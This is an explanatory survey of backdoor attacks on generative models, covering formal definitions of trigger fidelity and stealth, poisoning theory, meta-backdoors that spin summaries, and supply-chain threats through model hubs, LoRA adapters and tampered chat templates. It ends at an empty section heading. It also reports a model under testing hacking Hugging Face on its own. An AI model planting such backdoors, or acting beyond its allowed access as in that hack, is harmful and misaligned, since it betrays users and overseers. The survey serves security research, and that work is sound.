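# Backdoor attacks on generative models with open-ended families of triggers and targets

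## What is a backdoor in a generative model?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works as its users expect on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a secret signal, called the trigger, the model gives an output that the attacker chose. Security researchers also call a backdoor a trojan. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, uses the two words interchangeably.

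Many organisations lack the data, computing power and skill to train a large network, so they download one that somebody else trained or pay somebody else to train one. This exposes them to backdoors, because they can test whether the network does its job but have no simple way to check whether it does anything else.

An attacker trains a backdoor into a network on purpose, whereas an adversarial example is an input crafted to fool an honestly trained network by exploiting a weakness that nobody intended. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a problem throughout their programme, often because a detector had flagged a network's ordinary mistakes.

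Early research on backdoors dealt with classifiers, which sort inputs into labelled categories. A generative model produces images, sound or text instead of a label, so an attacker has far more outputs to choose from.

### How generative models work

A generative model learns the probability distribution behind a set of examples, such as photographs of faces, and then produces new examples that resemble them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training as a search for the model distribution that differs least from the data distribution, which is the distribution the examples came from. The data distribution is unknown, so training has to estimate the difference from a finite sample.

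In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) trained several models to generate handwritten digits, using MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of digits. The generator in such a model is a network G that turns a noise vector z, a list of 100 random numbers, into an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The space of all such vectors is the latent space. To get a digit, a user samples the 100 numbers from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve) and feeds them to G. A new sample gives a different digit. The distribution from which users sample z is the sampling distribution, P_sample. Training succeeds if G(z) follows the data distribution, P_data, whenever z follows P_sample.

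*Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, describes generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders as the two foundational families of generative models with a latent space, and diffusion models as the technology behind today's best systems.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two networks train against each other. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, users need only the generator.

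A variational autoencoder (VAE) also consists of two networks, but they work together. An encoder maps an image to a distribution over latent vectors, and a decoder rebuilds the image from a vector drawn from that distribution. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the latent vectors close to a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. This second requirement lets a user later generate new images by feeding random noise directly to the decoder.

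Diffusion models start from an image of pure noise and remove the noise over many steps. Many also take a text description of the desired image, so the input has two parts, the noise and the text.

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draw each token from a distribution that depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the terms p(x_i | x_1, ..., x_{i−1}). The model continues from the user's input, called the prompt.

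### A digit generator with one secret input

Suppose an attacker tampers with the digit generator so that it draws a small icon of a devil's face when given one particular noise vector. Rawat and colleagues ran this experiment, choosing the icon because it looks nothing like a handwritten digit, so a generator would not produce anything close to it without tampering.

The secret noise vector is the trigger and the icon is the target. The attacker wants the altered generator's output on the trigger to match the target closely, which is called target fidelity. The attacker also wants stealth, which means that on the noise vectors ordinary users draw, the output matches what a clean generator would have produced. A single set of weights must achieve both. Either goal is trivial without the other, since a generator that always outputs the target has perfect fidelity and an unaltered generator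 has perfect stealth.

A user is very unlikely to draw the trigger by chance, since a random draw from a normal distribution has zero probability of landing on any given point. The general definition of a backdoored generator keeps both aims but replaces the single vector and the single icon with probability distributions.

### Measuring fidelity and stealth

When the target is a single image, fidelity is easy to measure. Rawat and colleagues use target distortion (TarDis), the squared distance between the target image and the backdoored generator G*'s output on the trigger, ‖G*(z_trigger) − x_target‖². For their backdoored digit GANs, it was between 0.008 and 0.407. The closest image to the target icon that they found by searching the clean GAN's latent space was at a squared distance of about 821.

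Measuring stealth requires averaging over many ordinary inputs. If the clean generator G is available, one can feed the same noise z to G and the tampered generator G*, then average ‖G*(z) − G(z)‖² over draws from P_sample. This average is the expected distortion, and it is zero when the tampering has not changed any output a user would see.

Often no clean twin exists, and researchers then turn to the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual yardstick for image generators. It compares a batch of generated images with a batch of reference images. A pre-trained image-recognition network, Inception, converts every image into a vector of features. For each batch one computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors, and then

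FID = ‖μ_ref − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_ref + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_ref Σ_gen)^{1/2}).

A lower FID means that a model's images are closer to real ones. The clean digit GAN of Rawat and colleagues had an FID of 7.68, and four backdoored versions had values from 6.98 to 9.71. Two of the four scored better than the clean model, so a buyer who compared FIDs would have found nothing wrong with those two. FID is calculated from images made from random noise, which practically never produces the backdoor's output, so that output cannot shift the score. An FID is informative only when compared with those of other models of the same data. In the same study, a clean GAN for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, scored 51.4.

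The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce an output counted as a target. This is unambiguous for a classifier, whose output either is the attacker's label or is not, but for a generative model someone has to decide which outputs count. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, measures squared error when the target is one fixed image. When the trigger is supposed to swap one object for another, it uses an image classifier or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to check whether the swap took place.

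Two attack success rates for generative models are comparable only if the same test produced both, because the choice of test can decide the result. One team in the programme that Reese and colleagues describe looked for planted sentences in language models and compared its method with five older search techniques. When the test required an exact match with the suspected sentence, the older techniques scored zero on almost every model, and the team switched to a looser measure of overlapping words.

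### Backdoors in classifiers, 2017 to 2022

The history of backdoors starts with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which defines a trigger broadly as any secret property of the input that the attacker chooses. Formally, a function P assigns 1 to inputs with the property and 0 to all others, and infinitely many inputs can have the property. The experiments were much narrower. In one series, a single bright pixel in the corner of an MNIST image made a digit classifier label one digit as another. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without the backdoor, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images did not receive the false label.

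They then tested US traffic signs, and their networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker on them as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Ordinary testing would have missed these errors because the images a buyer sets aside for testing contain no triggers.

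Researchers varied the trigger before they varied the target. A fixed sticker in a fixed place is a weakness for the attacker, because a defender who obtains one triggered image can identify the trigger and retrain the network to ignore it. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) instead draws triggers from a distribution. In the simplest version, each image gets a new patch of random pixel values, placed at random in one of several positions. In the second, a small generative network makes the patches from noise. In the third, that network also receives a label and makes a patch that causes the backdoored model to predict that label.

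All three versions worked on close to 100% of triggered images. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored classifiers kept about 92% accuracy on clean images, compared with 92.4% for a clean classifier. This 2020 classifier attack therefore had a trigger family too large to list, though the triggers were in some respects less varied than that suggests. The experiments used four positions, and on MNIST the generative network produced patches that looked nearly alike until Salem and colleagues added more randomness to it. Even an enormous distribution over triggers can in practice stay close to a single pattern.

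Researchers next expanded the range of targets. Most earlier attacks were "all-to-one", where every triggered input gets the same false label, or "all-to-all", where the false label depends on the true one (for example, each digit is labeled as the next digit). Despite its name, an all-to-all attack still lets the attacker obtain only one false label for any given image.

Two papers from late 2022 removed this limit, and each describes itself as the first to combine several triggers with several targets. In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) let the attacker choose any target label when using the backdoor. The attacker uses a secret trigger function T, a neural network that takes an image x and a target label c and returns the image with a faint pattern added. The backdoored classifier f then satisfies f(T(c, x)) = c for every label c, while f(x) remains correct on clean images.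 When Doan and colleagues tested each image with every label other than its own, the attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on all four datasets, including TinyImageNet, which has 200 labels. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most one percentage point.

They also tried the obvious alternative, a separate fixed patch for each label. On TinyImageNet, this failed almost completely (0.3% success). When they altered more of the training data, success rose to 95%, but clean accuracy fell by about five points. Storing many separate trigger-target pairs in the network had much larger drawbacks in these tests than using a rule that generates the right trigger for each target.

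Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, proposed a more modest attack with N target labels and M interchangeable triggers for each. Their motivating example is a burglar who wants one face to open several managers' office doors. A defender who disables one trigger gains little, because the others still work. With up to ten triggers for each of up to five labels, the attack succeeded between 93.6% and 100% of the time on three standard datasets. Unlike Doan and colleagues, they needed to control only the training data, not the training process. But their triggers and targets still form a list of at most fifty pairs.

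### Labels and generated outputs

*Marksman Backdoor* lets an attacker make a classifier output any label on demand. This covers every possible target, because a classifier with M labels has only M possible answers. The network computes a continuous probability for each label, but the user acts on the label with the highest probability. The family of targets is therefore limited to M, even if the family of triggers is infinite.

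A generator has no such limit. Mathematically, the digit generator's output is a point in a continuous space with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. On a computer with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images is finite, but it is about 10^1888. Similarly, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce roughly 10^94 different sequences of twenty tokens.

A backdoor's target is open-ended when it consists of a whole class of outputs. A large output space allows such a target but does not guarantee one, since an attacker may want only a single image, such as the devil's face. Lin and colleagues sort the targets in diffusion models into five types: a fixed image, a patch stamped onto the picture, an added object, a replaced object and an imposed style. Only the fixed image resembles a label. If the trigger turns every dog into a cat, the rest of the picture still follows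 the user's description, so each description gives a different target image. The attacker has specified a rule and has probably never seen most of the pictures that satisfy it.

A defender can check a classifier by taking each label in turn and searching for a pattern that forces the network to output it. This takes ten searches for MNIST and 200 for TinyImageNet, but nobody can do the same for every image or paragraph a generative model could produce. *ConfGuard* (2025), which proposes a detector for language models, gives their large output space as one reason why defences built for classifiers do not carry over. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) adds that triggers are also hard to search for, because the candidate phrases form a very large discrete set that a defender cannot explore through small continuous adjustments, as one can with pixels.

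Attacks on generators followed the classifier work closely. They began with BAAAN, which attacked GANs and autoencoders, and later reached diffusion and language models. In the programme's literature review, Reese and colleagues describe the same progression, from simple misclassification to language models that write vulnerable code when a trigger appears. An attacker who wants vulnerable code does not need a particular program in mind, since any program with a usable security flaw is enough.

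## How can a backdoor be defined when its triggers and targets cannot be listed?

Most definitions of a backdoor still assume a single target. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) gives the usual form, in which a function τ inserts the trigger into an input x and the attacker picks a target label y_t. The backdoored model should output the correct label for x and y_t for τ(x). Reese and colleagues add a "backdoor region", the set of inputs that get the target label once they carry the trigger. This region can be infinite, but there is only one trigger function and one target label.

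Definitions for language models are looser. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the trigger can be an inserted word, a writing style or a grammatical pattern, and the model must respond with whatever the attacker specified. This definition allows open-ended triggers, since nobody could list every sentence in a given style. It does not cover how an attacker would specify a large family of responses or how to check that the model produces them.

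### Two conditions on a generator

Rawat and colleagues dealt with both problems in 2021, in a paper they extended in 2022, by using probability distributions in place of the single trigger and the single target. To P_sample and P_data, the attacker adds P_trigger, a distribution over the latent space, and P_target, a distribution over outputs. The attack succeeds if the backdoored generator G* meets two conditions:

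- (O1) Target fidelity: if Z* follows P_trigger, then G*(Z*) follows P_target.
- (O2) Stealth: if Z follows P_sample, then G*(Z) follows P_data.

O2 is also the goal of honest training, so only O1 is particular to the attack.

The devil's-face attack is the simplest case. P_trigger gives all its probability to one noise vector and P_target to one image, so both distributions are point masses. O1 then reduces to the equation G*(z_trigger) = x_target, and target distortion measures how far the generator is from satisfying it.

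With larger families of triggers and targets, O1 constrains only the overall distribution of outputs, not which trigger gives which target. To train a generator, Rawat and colleagues fix this pairing with a function ρ that assigns an output to each trigger so that ρ(Z*) follows P_target. They penalise the average of ‖G*(Z*) − ρ(Z*)‖² over the triggers. If this average is zero, O1 holds. The converse is false, because a generator could match P_target while pairing triggers and targets differently. An attacker who needs a particular output on demand therefore needs a stronger condition than O1.

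O2 also applies to the outputs as a group. Suppose G is a perfect clean generator and G*(z) = G(−z). The normal distribution is symmetric, so G* produces the same distribution of images as G and satisfies O2. Its expected distortion could still be large, because G and G* give different images for the same noise vector. Low expected distortion is good evidence of stealth, but O2 does not require it.

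### Triggers that fill a line

A small invented example shows how both conditions can hold for infinite families. Suppose the latent space has two coordinates, z₁ and z₂, which users draw independently from a standard normal distribution, and the output is a single number instead of an image. Ordinary outputs should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the attacker wants outputs spread evenly between 2 and 3.

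The attacker chooses as triggers all points with z₁ = 0, with z₂ again following a standard normal distribution. These points fill the vertical axis of the plane. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal draw is below t. If t itself is a standard normal draw, Φ(t) is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Now define

G*(z₁, z₂) = 2 + Φ(z₂) if z₁ = 0, and G*(z₁, z₂) = Φ(z₁) otherwise.

The trigger (0, 0) gives 2.5 and the trigger (0, 1) gives about 2.84. Over all triggers, the outputs are spread evenly between 2 and 3, so O1 holds. An ordinary user has zero probability of drawing z₁ = 0 exactly, so the user's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and O2 holds too.

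Rawat and colleagues used a larger version of this design in one experiment. Their latent space had 100 coordinates, and their triggers were the vectors whose first 50 coordinates were zero and whose other 50 followed a standard normal distribution.

The toy generator's output jumps, which is its one unrealistic feature. The input (0.001, 1) gives 0.50, while the nearby input (0, 1) gives 2.84. A standard neural network computes a continuous function, so its output would have to pass through the values in between as the input moved from one point to the other.

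### How many triggers does an attacker need?

Rawat and colleagues derive two necessary conditions from their definition and state them together as Proposition 1. One of them compares sizes: O1 can hold only if the support of P_trigger has at least as many elements as the support of P_target. The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that has probability one. (A closed set contains all its limit points. The interval from 0 to 1 is closed if it includes both ends.)

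The condition is clearly right for finite families, because a generator gives one output for each input, so ten triggers can produce at most ten targets. But having enough triggers does not guarantee success, because the probabilities must also match. For example, two equally likely triggers cannot produce one target a third of the time and another two thirds of the time.

This argument treats the generator as a fixed function of its input. However, a language model that samples its words can answer one prompt in many ways, and a diffusion model can draw many pictures from one description. The proposition applies to such models only if the random numbers count as part of the input, in which case a single trigger phrase corresponds to a very large set of triggers.

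For infinite families, the condition as written can fail. Suppose the latent space is the real line and P_trigger gives probability 1/2 to the number 1, 1/4 to the number 2, 1/8 to the number 3, and so on. The whole numbers form a closed set, so the support of P_trigger is the positive whole numbers. This set is countable, meaning its elements can be arranged in a sequence. The rational numbers between 0 and 1 are also countable, so we can list them as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. Let G* send each n to qₙ, and join the points (n, qₙ) with straight lines to make G* continuous.

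The outputs on triggers now follow a distribution that gives positive probability to every rational number between 0 and 1. Any closed set with probability one must contain these rationals and their limit points, which make up the entire uncountable interval from 0 to 1. If the attacker chooses this distribution as P_target, O1 holds exactly even though the support of P_target is larger than the support of P_trigger.

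This is a flaw in the wording and does not affect the attacks that Rawat and colleagues tested. The corrected statement is that if some countable set of triggers, closed or not, has probability one, then so does some countable set of targets, closed or not. The original wording is correct when the generator is continuous and the support of P_trigger is bounded, because a continuous function maps a closed and bounded set to a closed set.

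Even after the repair, the condition rules out very little. A line contains as many points as a plane or a 784-dimensional space, so a single line of triggers has enough points for any family of images. Comparing dimensions is more informative than counting points. In *Size-Noise Tradeoffs in Generative Networks*, Bailey and Telgarsky (2018) studied generators without backdoors that receive fewer random numbers than they output. A network that receives one random number and outputs two can only trace a curve in the plane. To imitate a uniform distribution over a square, the curve has to wind back and forth until it passes close to every point in the square.

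The error here is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. ReLU networks compute functions made of straight pieces, and their error in the square example is at least a constant divided by the number of pieces. The maximum number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of layers, so deep networks can make the error very small.

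*Constructive Universal High-Dimensional Distribution Generation through Deep ReLU Networks* (Perekrestenko, Müller and Bölcskei, 2020) extends this from uniform distributions to any distribution on the square whose density does not change too abruptly. As the network gets deeper, one random input becomes as good as two. In principle, then, a narrow family of triggers can support a much richer family of targets, but this takes a larger network. Both papers show that such a network exists, but neither shows that training would find it. They also don't require the network to behave normally on other inputs, which O2 does require.

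### Why ordinary users must have no chance of drawing a trigger

The other half of Proposition 1 applies when the supports of P_target and P_data do not overlap. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a model meant to produce nursery rhymes and a target distribution of hate speech. O2 can then hold only if the support of P_trigger has zero probability under P_sample. If users drew triggers one time in a thousand, one output in a thousand would be hate speech, and the outputs would no longer follow P_data.

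Triggers can have zero probability and still lie inside the region from which users draw. The vertical axis in the toy example runs through the middle of that region, but has zero probability because it has no area.

The argument holds only if the generator is continuous, which the proposition does not mention. Suppose P_trigger gives positive probability to every rational number on the line and none to anything else. Its support is the whole line, because the rationals come arbitrarily close to every point. A discontinuous generator could output the target on rational numbers and ordinary data everywhere else. Users who draw from a normal distribution have zero probability of drawing a rational number, so O1 and O2 both hold, yet the support of P_trigger has probability one under P_sample. A continuous generator cannot behave this way, because if it gives target outputs on all the rationals,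 it must also give them on the irrational numbers.

But continuity also creates a difficulty for the attacker. Suppose a trigger produces an output outside the support of P_data. Because the support is closed, all outputs close enough to this one also lie outside it, and by continuity, noise vectors near the trigger produce such outputs. A normal distribution gives every neighbourhood of the trigger positive probability, so ordinary users will sometimes see outputs outside the support. When the targets lie outside the support of P_data, a continuous generator with normally distributed noise therefore cannot satisfy both O1 and O2 exactly. Rawat and colleagues turn this result into a second proposition about detection.

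In the toy example, the jump can be replaced with a steady rise across a strip that extends 0.01 to either side of the axis. About 0.8% of ordinary draws land in this strip, and roughly three quarters of those give a number above 1. So about 0.6% of the outputs users see would be above 1, which is impossible for a clean generator. A strip half as wide would halve this share, but the output would have to change twice as fast.

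A function's Lipschitz constant is the greatest rate at which its output can change relative to its input. In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) proved that GANs and VAEs need a large Lipschitz constant to produce data that fall into well-separated groups, such as two very different kinds of image. A backdoored generator has a similar problem at the edge of its trigger set, but the theorem does not directly apply there because it concerns groups that ordinary users are meant to see. Salmona and colleagues also found in experiments that diffusion models do not have this limitation.

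Real networks only approximate the exact conditions, so researchers have to report how close they came. Small errors in fidelity or stealth do not mean that an attack failed.

When the two supports overlap, triggers can have positive probability. Rawat and colleagues mention two examples. In one, a model should produce anonymised data, but the targets contain real personal information. In the other, a model should produce de-biased data, but the targets are biased against a disadvantaged group. Many individual records could belong to either distribution.

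When triggers overlap with ordinary inputs, even a clean model can satisfy O1 and O2. Suppose a clean version of the toy generator always outputs Φ(z₁), and let the "triggers" be all ordinary inputs with z₁ below zero. On these inputs, the outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. If we call this distribution P_target, the clean generator satisfies both conditions. The definition therefore identifies an attack only when the attacker has chosen a target distribution that a clean model would not produce on those inputs.

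### A test instead of a distribution

A summarisation model's output needs to reflect the meaning of its input, whereas a GAN's noise vector has no meaning for the output to reflect. An attacker might want a positive summary of every article that mentions a certain company, but each summary should still fit its article. A single distribution P_target, which is the same for all inputs, cannot represent this goal.

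*Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) defines the target with a yes/no test instead of a list. It starts from an older definition, in which a backdoored model learns a main task that maps normal inputs to normal outputs and a backdoor task that maps triggered inputs to outputs the attacker chose. The paper replaces the backdoor task with a function t*_meta from outputs to {0, 1}, which returns 1 if an output meets the attacker's objective. The target is then every output that passes this test, and the paper calls a backdoor defined this way a meta-backdoor.

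For a classifier, the test checks only whether the label is the one the attacker wanted, so the older definition is a special case. For positive summaries, the test is a machine-learning model that judges sentiment. In the later *Spinning Language Models* (2021), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also use tests for toxic language and for whether a text implies a given claim.

The attack succeeds only if the model passes the test and still does its main task on triggered inputs. A summariser that answered every triggered article with the same cheerful sentence would pass the sentiment test but fail to summarise. O1 has no such requirement, so the output on a trigger can be unrelated to the main task, such as a devil's face among digits.

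The output of a meta-backdoor must be correct and also pass the attacker's test, so meta-backdoors are possible only when an input has more than one correct output. If there is only one, either it already passes the test and no attack is necessary, or it fails and no correct output can satisfy the attacker. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore exclude sentiment classification and part-of-speech tagging, where each word has one correct grammatical label. Summaries and translations qualify because people accept many different versions. Code also qualifies, because a program can do what the user asked and still contain a security flaw. An attack that draws a cat when the user asked for a dog does not qualify, because the picture contradicts the request.

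The test defines a set of acceptable outputs but no distribution over them. A model could pass it with widely varied summaries or by working one stock phrase into every summary. O1 is stricter because the outputs must reproduce the whole of P_target. The definition also depends heavily on how sentiment and main-task performance are measured. A sentiment model can be wrong about what readers would find positive. For the main task, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use ROUGE and BLEU, standard scores that count the words and phrases an output shares with a text written by a person. As they acknowledge, neither score measures truthfulness, so a summary can count as accurate and still contain a false statement.

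### Success as a rate of learning

The definitions so far describe a finished model. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) ask whether a model will acquire the backdoor as its training set grows. In their setting, the attacker can alter only the training data. The attacker adds the trigger, a constant vector η, to the input in a fixed share p of the n training examples.

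They measure a model's performance by its risk, meaning its expected error. An attack succeeds if

max{r_clean(poisoned model), r_backdoor(poisoned model)} ≲ r_clean(clean model).

The symbol ≲ means "at most a constant multiple of, as n grows", so the poisoned model's error must shrink at least as fast as a clean model's would, on both ordinary and triggered inputs.

Wang and colleagues consider a generative model that learns the distribution of outputs Y for each input X. The attacker pairs each triggered input X + η with an output drawn from a target distribution, so the targets can form an open-ended family. Wang and colleagues prove that if clean inputs do not vary in some direction u, then any trigger η = s·u with s > 0 succeeds, however small s is.

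For the proof, the clean inputs can be pictured as points on a flat sheet, with u pointing straight up from it. The trigger moves an input off the sheet, where no clean inputs lie. All training examples on the sheet are therefore clean, and the correct output distribution at each point is the same as it would be without the attack. The poisoned data define a larger learning problem whose clean and triggered parts do not interfere. If the model's risk on this combined problem is r, its risk is at most r/(1 − p) on clean inputs and at most r/p on triggered ones. The result follows because Wang and colleagues assume that the combined problem is about as easy to learn as the clean one.

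This attack, too, works because ordinary inputs have zero probability of falling where the triggers are. But the theorem does not cover the GANs of Rawat and colleagues, because their normally distributed noise varies in every direction. For classifiers with normally distributed inputs, Wang and colleagues proved a result less favourable to the attacker, in which the trigger's length has to grow in proportion to the square root of ln n even in the best direction.

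Their definition allows large constant factors. If one training example in fifty is poisoned, an attack still counts as a success when its error on triggered inputs is fifty times r. The theorem therefore describes what happens with unlimited data and gives little information about a particular model. Wang and colleagues also leave open what happens when the poisoned share shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

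In a small experiment, they trained a diffusion model to draw handwritten digits from class labels and added an eleventh label, whose images were sevens with a square patch in the corner. The mean squared error was below 0.01 for both the new label and the original ones. This result agrees with the theorem but is a weak test of it, because one would expect a model that can learn ten classes to learn an eleventh.

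The definition's biggest restriction is on the triggers. There can be infinitely many triggered inputs X + η, but they all use the same shift η, so a defender who finds η knows the whole trigger. The definition also excludes attackers who control the training process or edit the finished model.

### Triggers that were absent from training

In all of these definitions, the attacker can train the model on the same triggers, or the same kind of triggers, that will later activate the backdoor. Salem and colleagues, for example, drew random patches from the same distribution in training and testing. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a backdoor whose training and test triggers differ. The victim's training data contain a single trigger, called the anchor. When the attacker later uses the backdoor, the attacker draws triggers from a distribution Q_te whose support excludes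 the anchor, so none of them appeared in the training data.

Their definition uses two success rates. ASR_A is the share of anchor-triggered inputs that get the target label, and ASR_F is the average share for triggers drawn from Q_te. The trigger generalisation gap is ASR_A − ASR_F, or zero if the family does better than the anchor. An attack has what they call backdoor generalisation if ASR_F is high, the gap is small, and both accuracy on clean inputs and trigger visibility stay within set limits. The definition gives no numerical threshold for "high" or "small".

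Feng and colleagues tested their attack on 75 combinations of dataset, network and share of poisoned data, and ASR_F was at least 90% in every one. In their standard setting, with CIFAR-10 images, the anchor worked 99.5% of the time and triggers from the unseen family worked 97.1% of the time. This family consisted of triggers that a substitute model, trained by the attacker, represented internally in much the same way as the anchor. Random variants of the anchor from the same restricted set of patterns worked only 75% of the time, and variants from outside that set worked 10.1% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

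An average over a family of triggers can hide some that never work, so Feng and colleagues also report how much the success rate varied between triggers. The standard deviation was 1.7 percentage points in the standard setting and 9.9 for the random variants.

The definition's weak point is that Q_te only has to exclude the anchor itself. A family of triggers that differ imperceptibly from the anchor would qualify, and a network that responds to the anchor would probably respond to those too. Feng and colleagues seek variety when they construct their families, but the definition sets no minimum for it. A high ASR_F is therefore impressive only if the triggers in the family differ substantially from one another and from the anchor. The experiments also used only image classifiers with one target class, so only the trigger was open-ended.

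## Which attackers and victims does the definition cover?

O1 and O2 describe how a backdoored generator behaves, but not who tampered with it, how a trigger reaches it or whom it harms. Rawat and colleagues address these questions in a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker and the defender want and can do. In their model, the typical victim is a company that cannot train its own generator and gets a trained one from a third party, which may be malicious.

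### Who downloads models, and from whom

Their main example is StyleGAN, a GAN that generates 1024 by 1024 pixel images of faces. Training it reportedly took more than 41 days on a Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Presenting the work at the Black Hat security conference, Levacher (2021) predicted that most users would have to get their GANs from third parties they might not be able to trust.

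People now download models on a very large scale, but few of these models are GANs. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Among the most popular models, GANs and VAEs accounted for 2.8% of downloads in 2025 and diffusion models for 19.5%. The average downloaded model had 20.8 billion parameters, about 800 times as many as StyleGAN. A few very large models raise this average, and the median was 406 million, but few users could train even a model of that size as easily as they could download it.

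The suppliers have changed too. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17% to 39%. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models, for example by compressing them, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. A user who trusts a model's original maker may still depend on a stranger who converted the file. Users also have less to inspect, because the share of downloads that went to models with available training data fell from 79.3% to about 39%.

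*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the lineage of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants in a family tree spanning five generations. Only 67% of all the models had a model card, the page where developers document a model.

Many people now download only an adapter, a small file of weight changes that they add to a base model. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public sites host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters and that users often deploy them after a quick check at most. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), no institution reviews these adapters, and their weights are hard to inspect for hidden behaviour.

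Adapters weaken the link between training cost and risk in the StyleGAN example. They are much cheaper to train than whole models, so many users presumably download them for convenience, and an attacker can make one cheaply too. An adapter can carry a backdoor even when the base model is clean and comes from a reputable company, so *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) treats the adapter file as what a defender has to check.

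There is little evidence that anyone has used this opportunity to spread learned backdoors. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and that tests of models from public repositories had found no coordinated attacks. This is only moderately reassuring, because they also report that detectors which analyse weights are much less effective on large models.

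Attackers do use the same websites to spread ordinary malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of 3.27 million public repositories that found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The attackers had tampered with the model files and the chat template, a small program that formats each prompt before the model reads it. In one campaign, a phrase in the user's message activated hidden instructions in the template. If the template counts as part of the model, this attack fits the behavioural definition of a backdoor, although it did not depend on anything the network had learned. A scan of templates and file structure would not find a backdoor in the weights.

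Choosing a reputable supplier does not help if someone breaks into the website that hosts the model. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at Wiz, a security company, gained unauthorised access to public and private models on Hugging Face. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

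### What the attacker can reach before release

Some attackers can alter only the training data. Hou and colleagues' classifier attack and Wang and colleagues' theorem both assume this, which is realistic for models trained on the web because nobody can check all the material. Reese and colleagues note that large datasets are often spread across many servers, and that a server's web address can expire and pass to a new owner who changes what it hosts.

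An attacker who controls the training procedure can also change what the network learns to optimise. A contractor hired to train a model has this power, and so does an employee of the developer. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged model training by altering code. But an outsider who wants to train a backdoored generator from scratch needs the data, hardware and skill that the victim lacks.

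Tampering with a finished model is easier than training one. Rawat and colleagues point out that the attacker may need no training data, and they altered StyleGAN in less than a day on the same type of processor that would have taken 41 days to train it. The computation that training requires therefore leads victims to get models from third parties, but it does not stop attackers from tampering with them.

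Adapters give attackers similar access. In *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026), the attacker distributes an adapter for a language model that turns instructions into robot commands. The attacker can influence only the extra training (fine-tuning) that produces the adapter, and cannot access the robot's software or the prompts people later type.

### What the attacker controls afterwards

A planted backdoor activates only when the model receives a trigger. For a generator that runs on random noise, Rawat and colleagues consider attackers who can set all or part of the noise vector, and attackers who know or can set the seed of the random number generator. They also consider an attacker who controls nothing and knows only that the victim is using the model. How much control the attacker needs depends on where the triggers lie relative to P_sample.

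Suppose users draw every component of the noise from between −1 and 1, and every trigger has a component equal to 5. No ordinary draw can be a trigger, so someone has to interfere with the input. If the triggers are all the vectors whose first component is 5, the attacker only needs to control that component. Rawat and colleagues write that the attacker needs full control of the input in such cases, which is slightly too strong for open-ended families.

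Triggers can also lie among the points that users might draw and still have zero probability, so true randomness would never produce one. But computers usually generate "random" numbers with a deterministic algorithm whose starting value, the seed, determines the whole sequence. An attacker who knows or guesses the victim's seed in advance can predict a vector that the victim will draw and build the backdoor around it. The victim will then produce a target without the attacker doing anything more. Learning the seed after release does not help an attacker who cannot change the inputs, because the triggers are already fixed and the victim's sequence almost certainly contains none of them. Rawat and colleagues therefore advise victims to secure their random number generation and warn that sample code supplied with a model can set the seed.

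If the triggers have positive probability, ordinary users will activate the backdoor by chance, so the attacker needs no control. By Proposition 1, this is compatible with O2 only when the target distribution overlaps with the data distribution.

### Users who supply the trigger themselves

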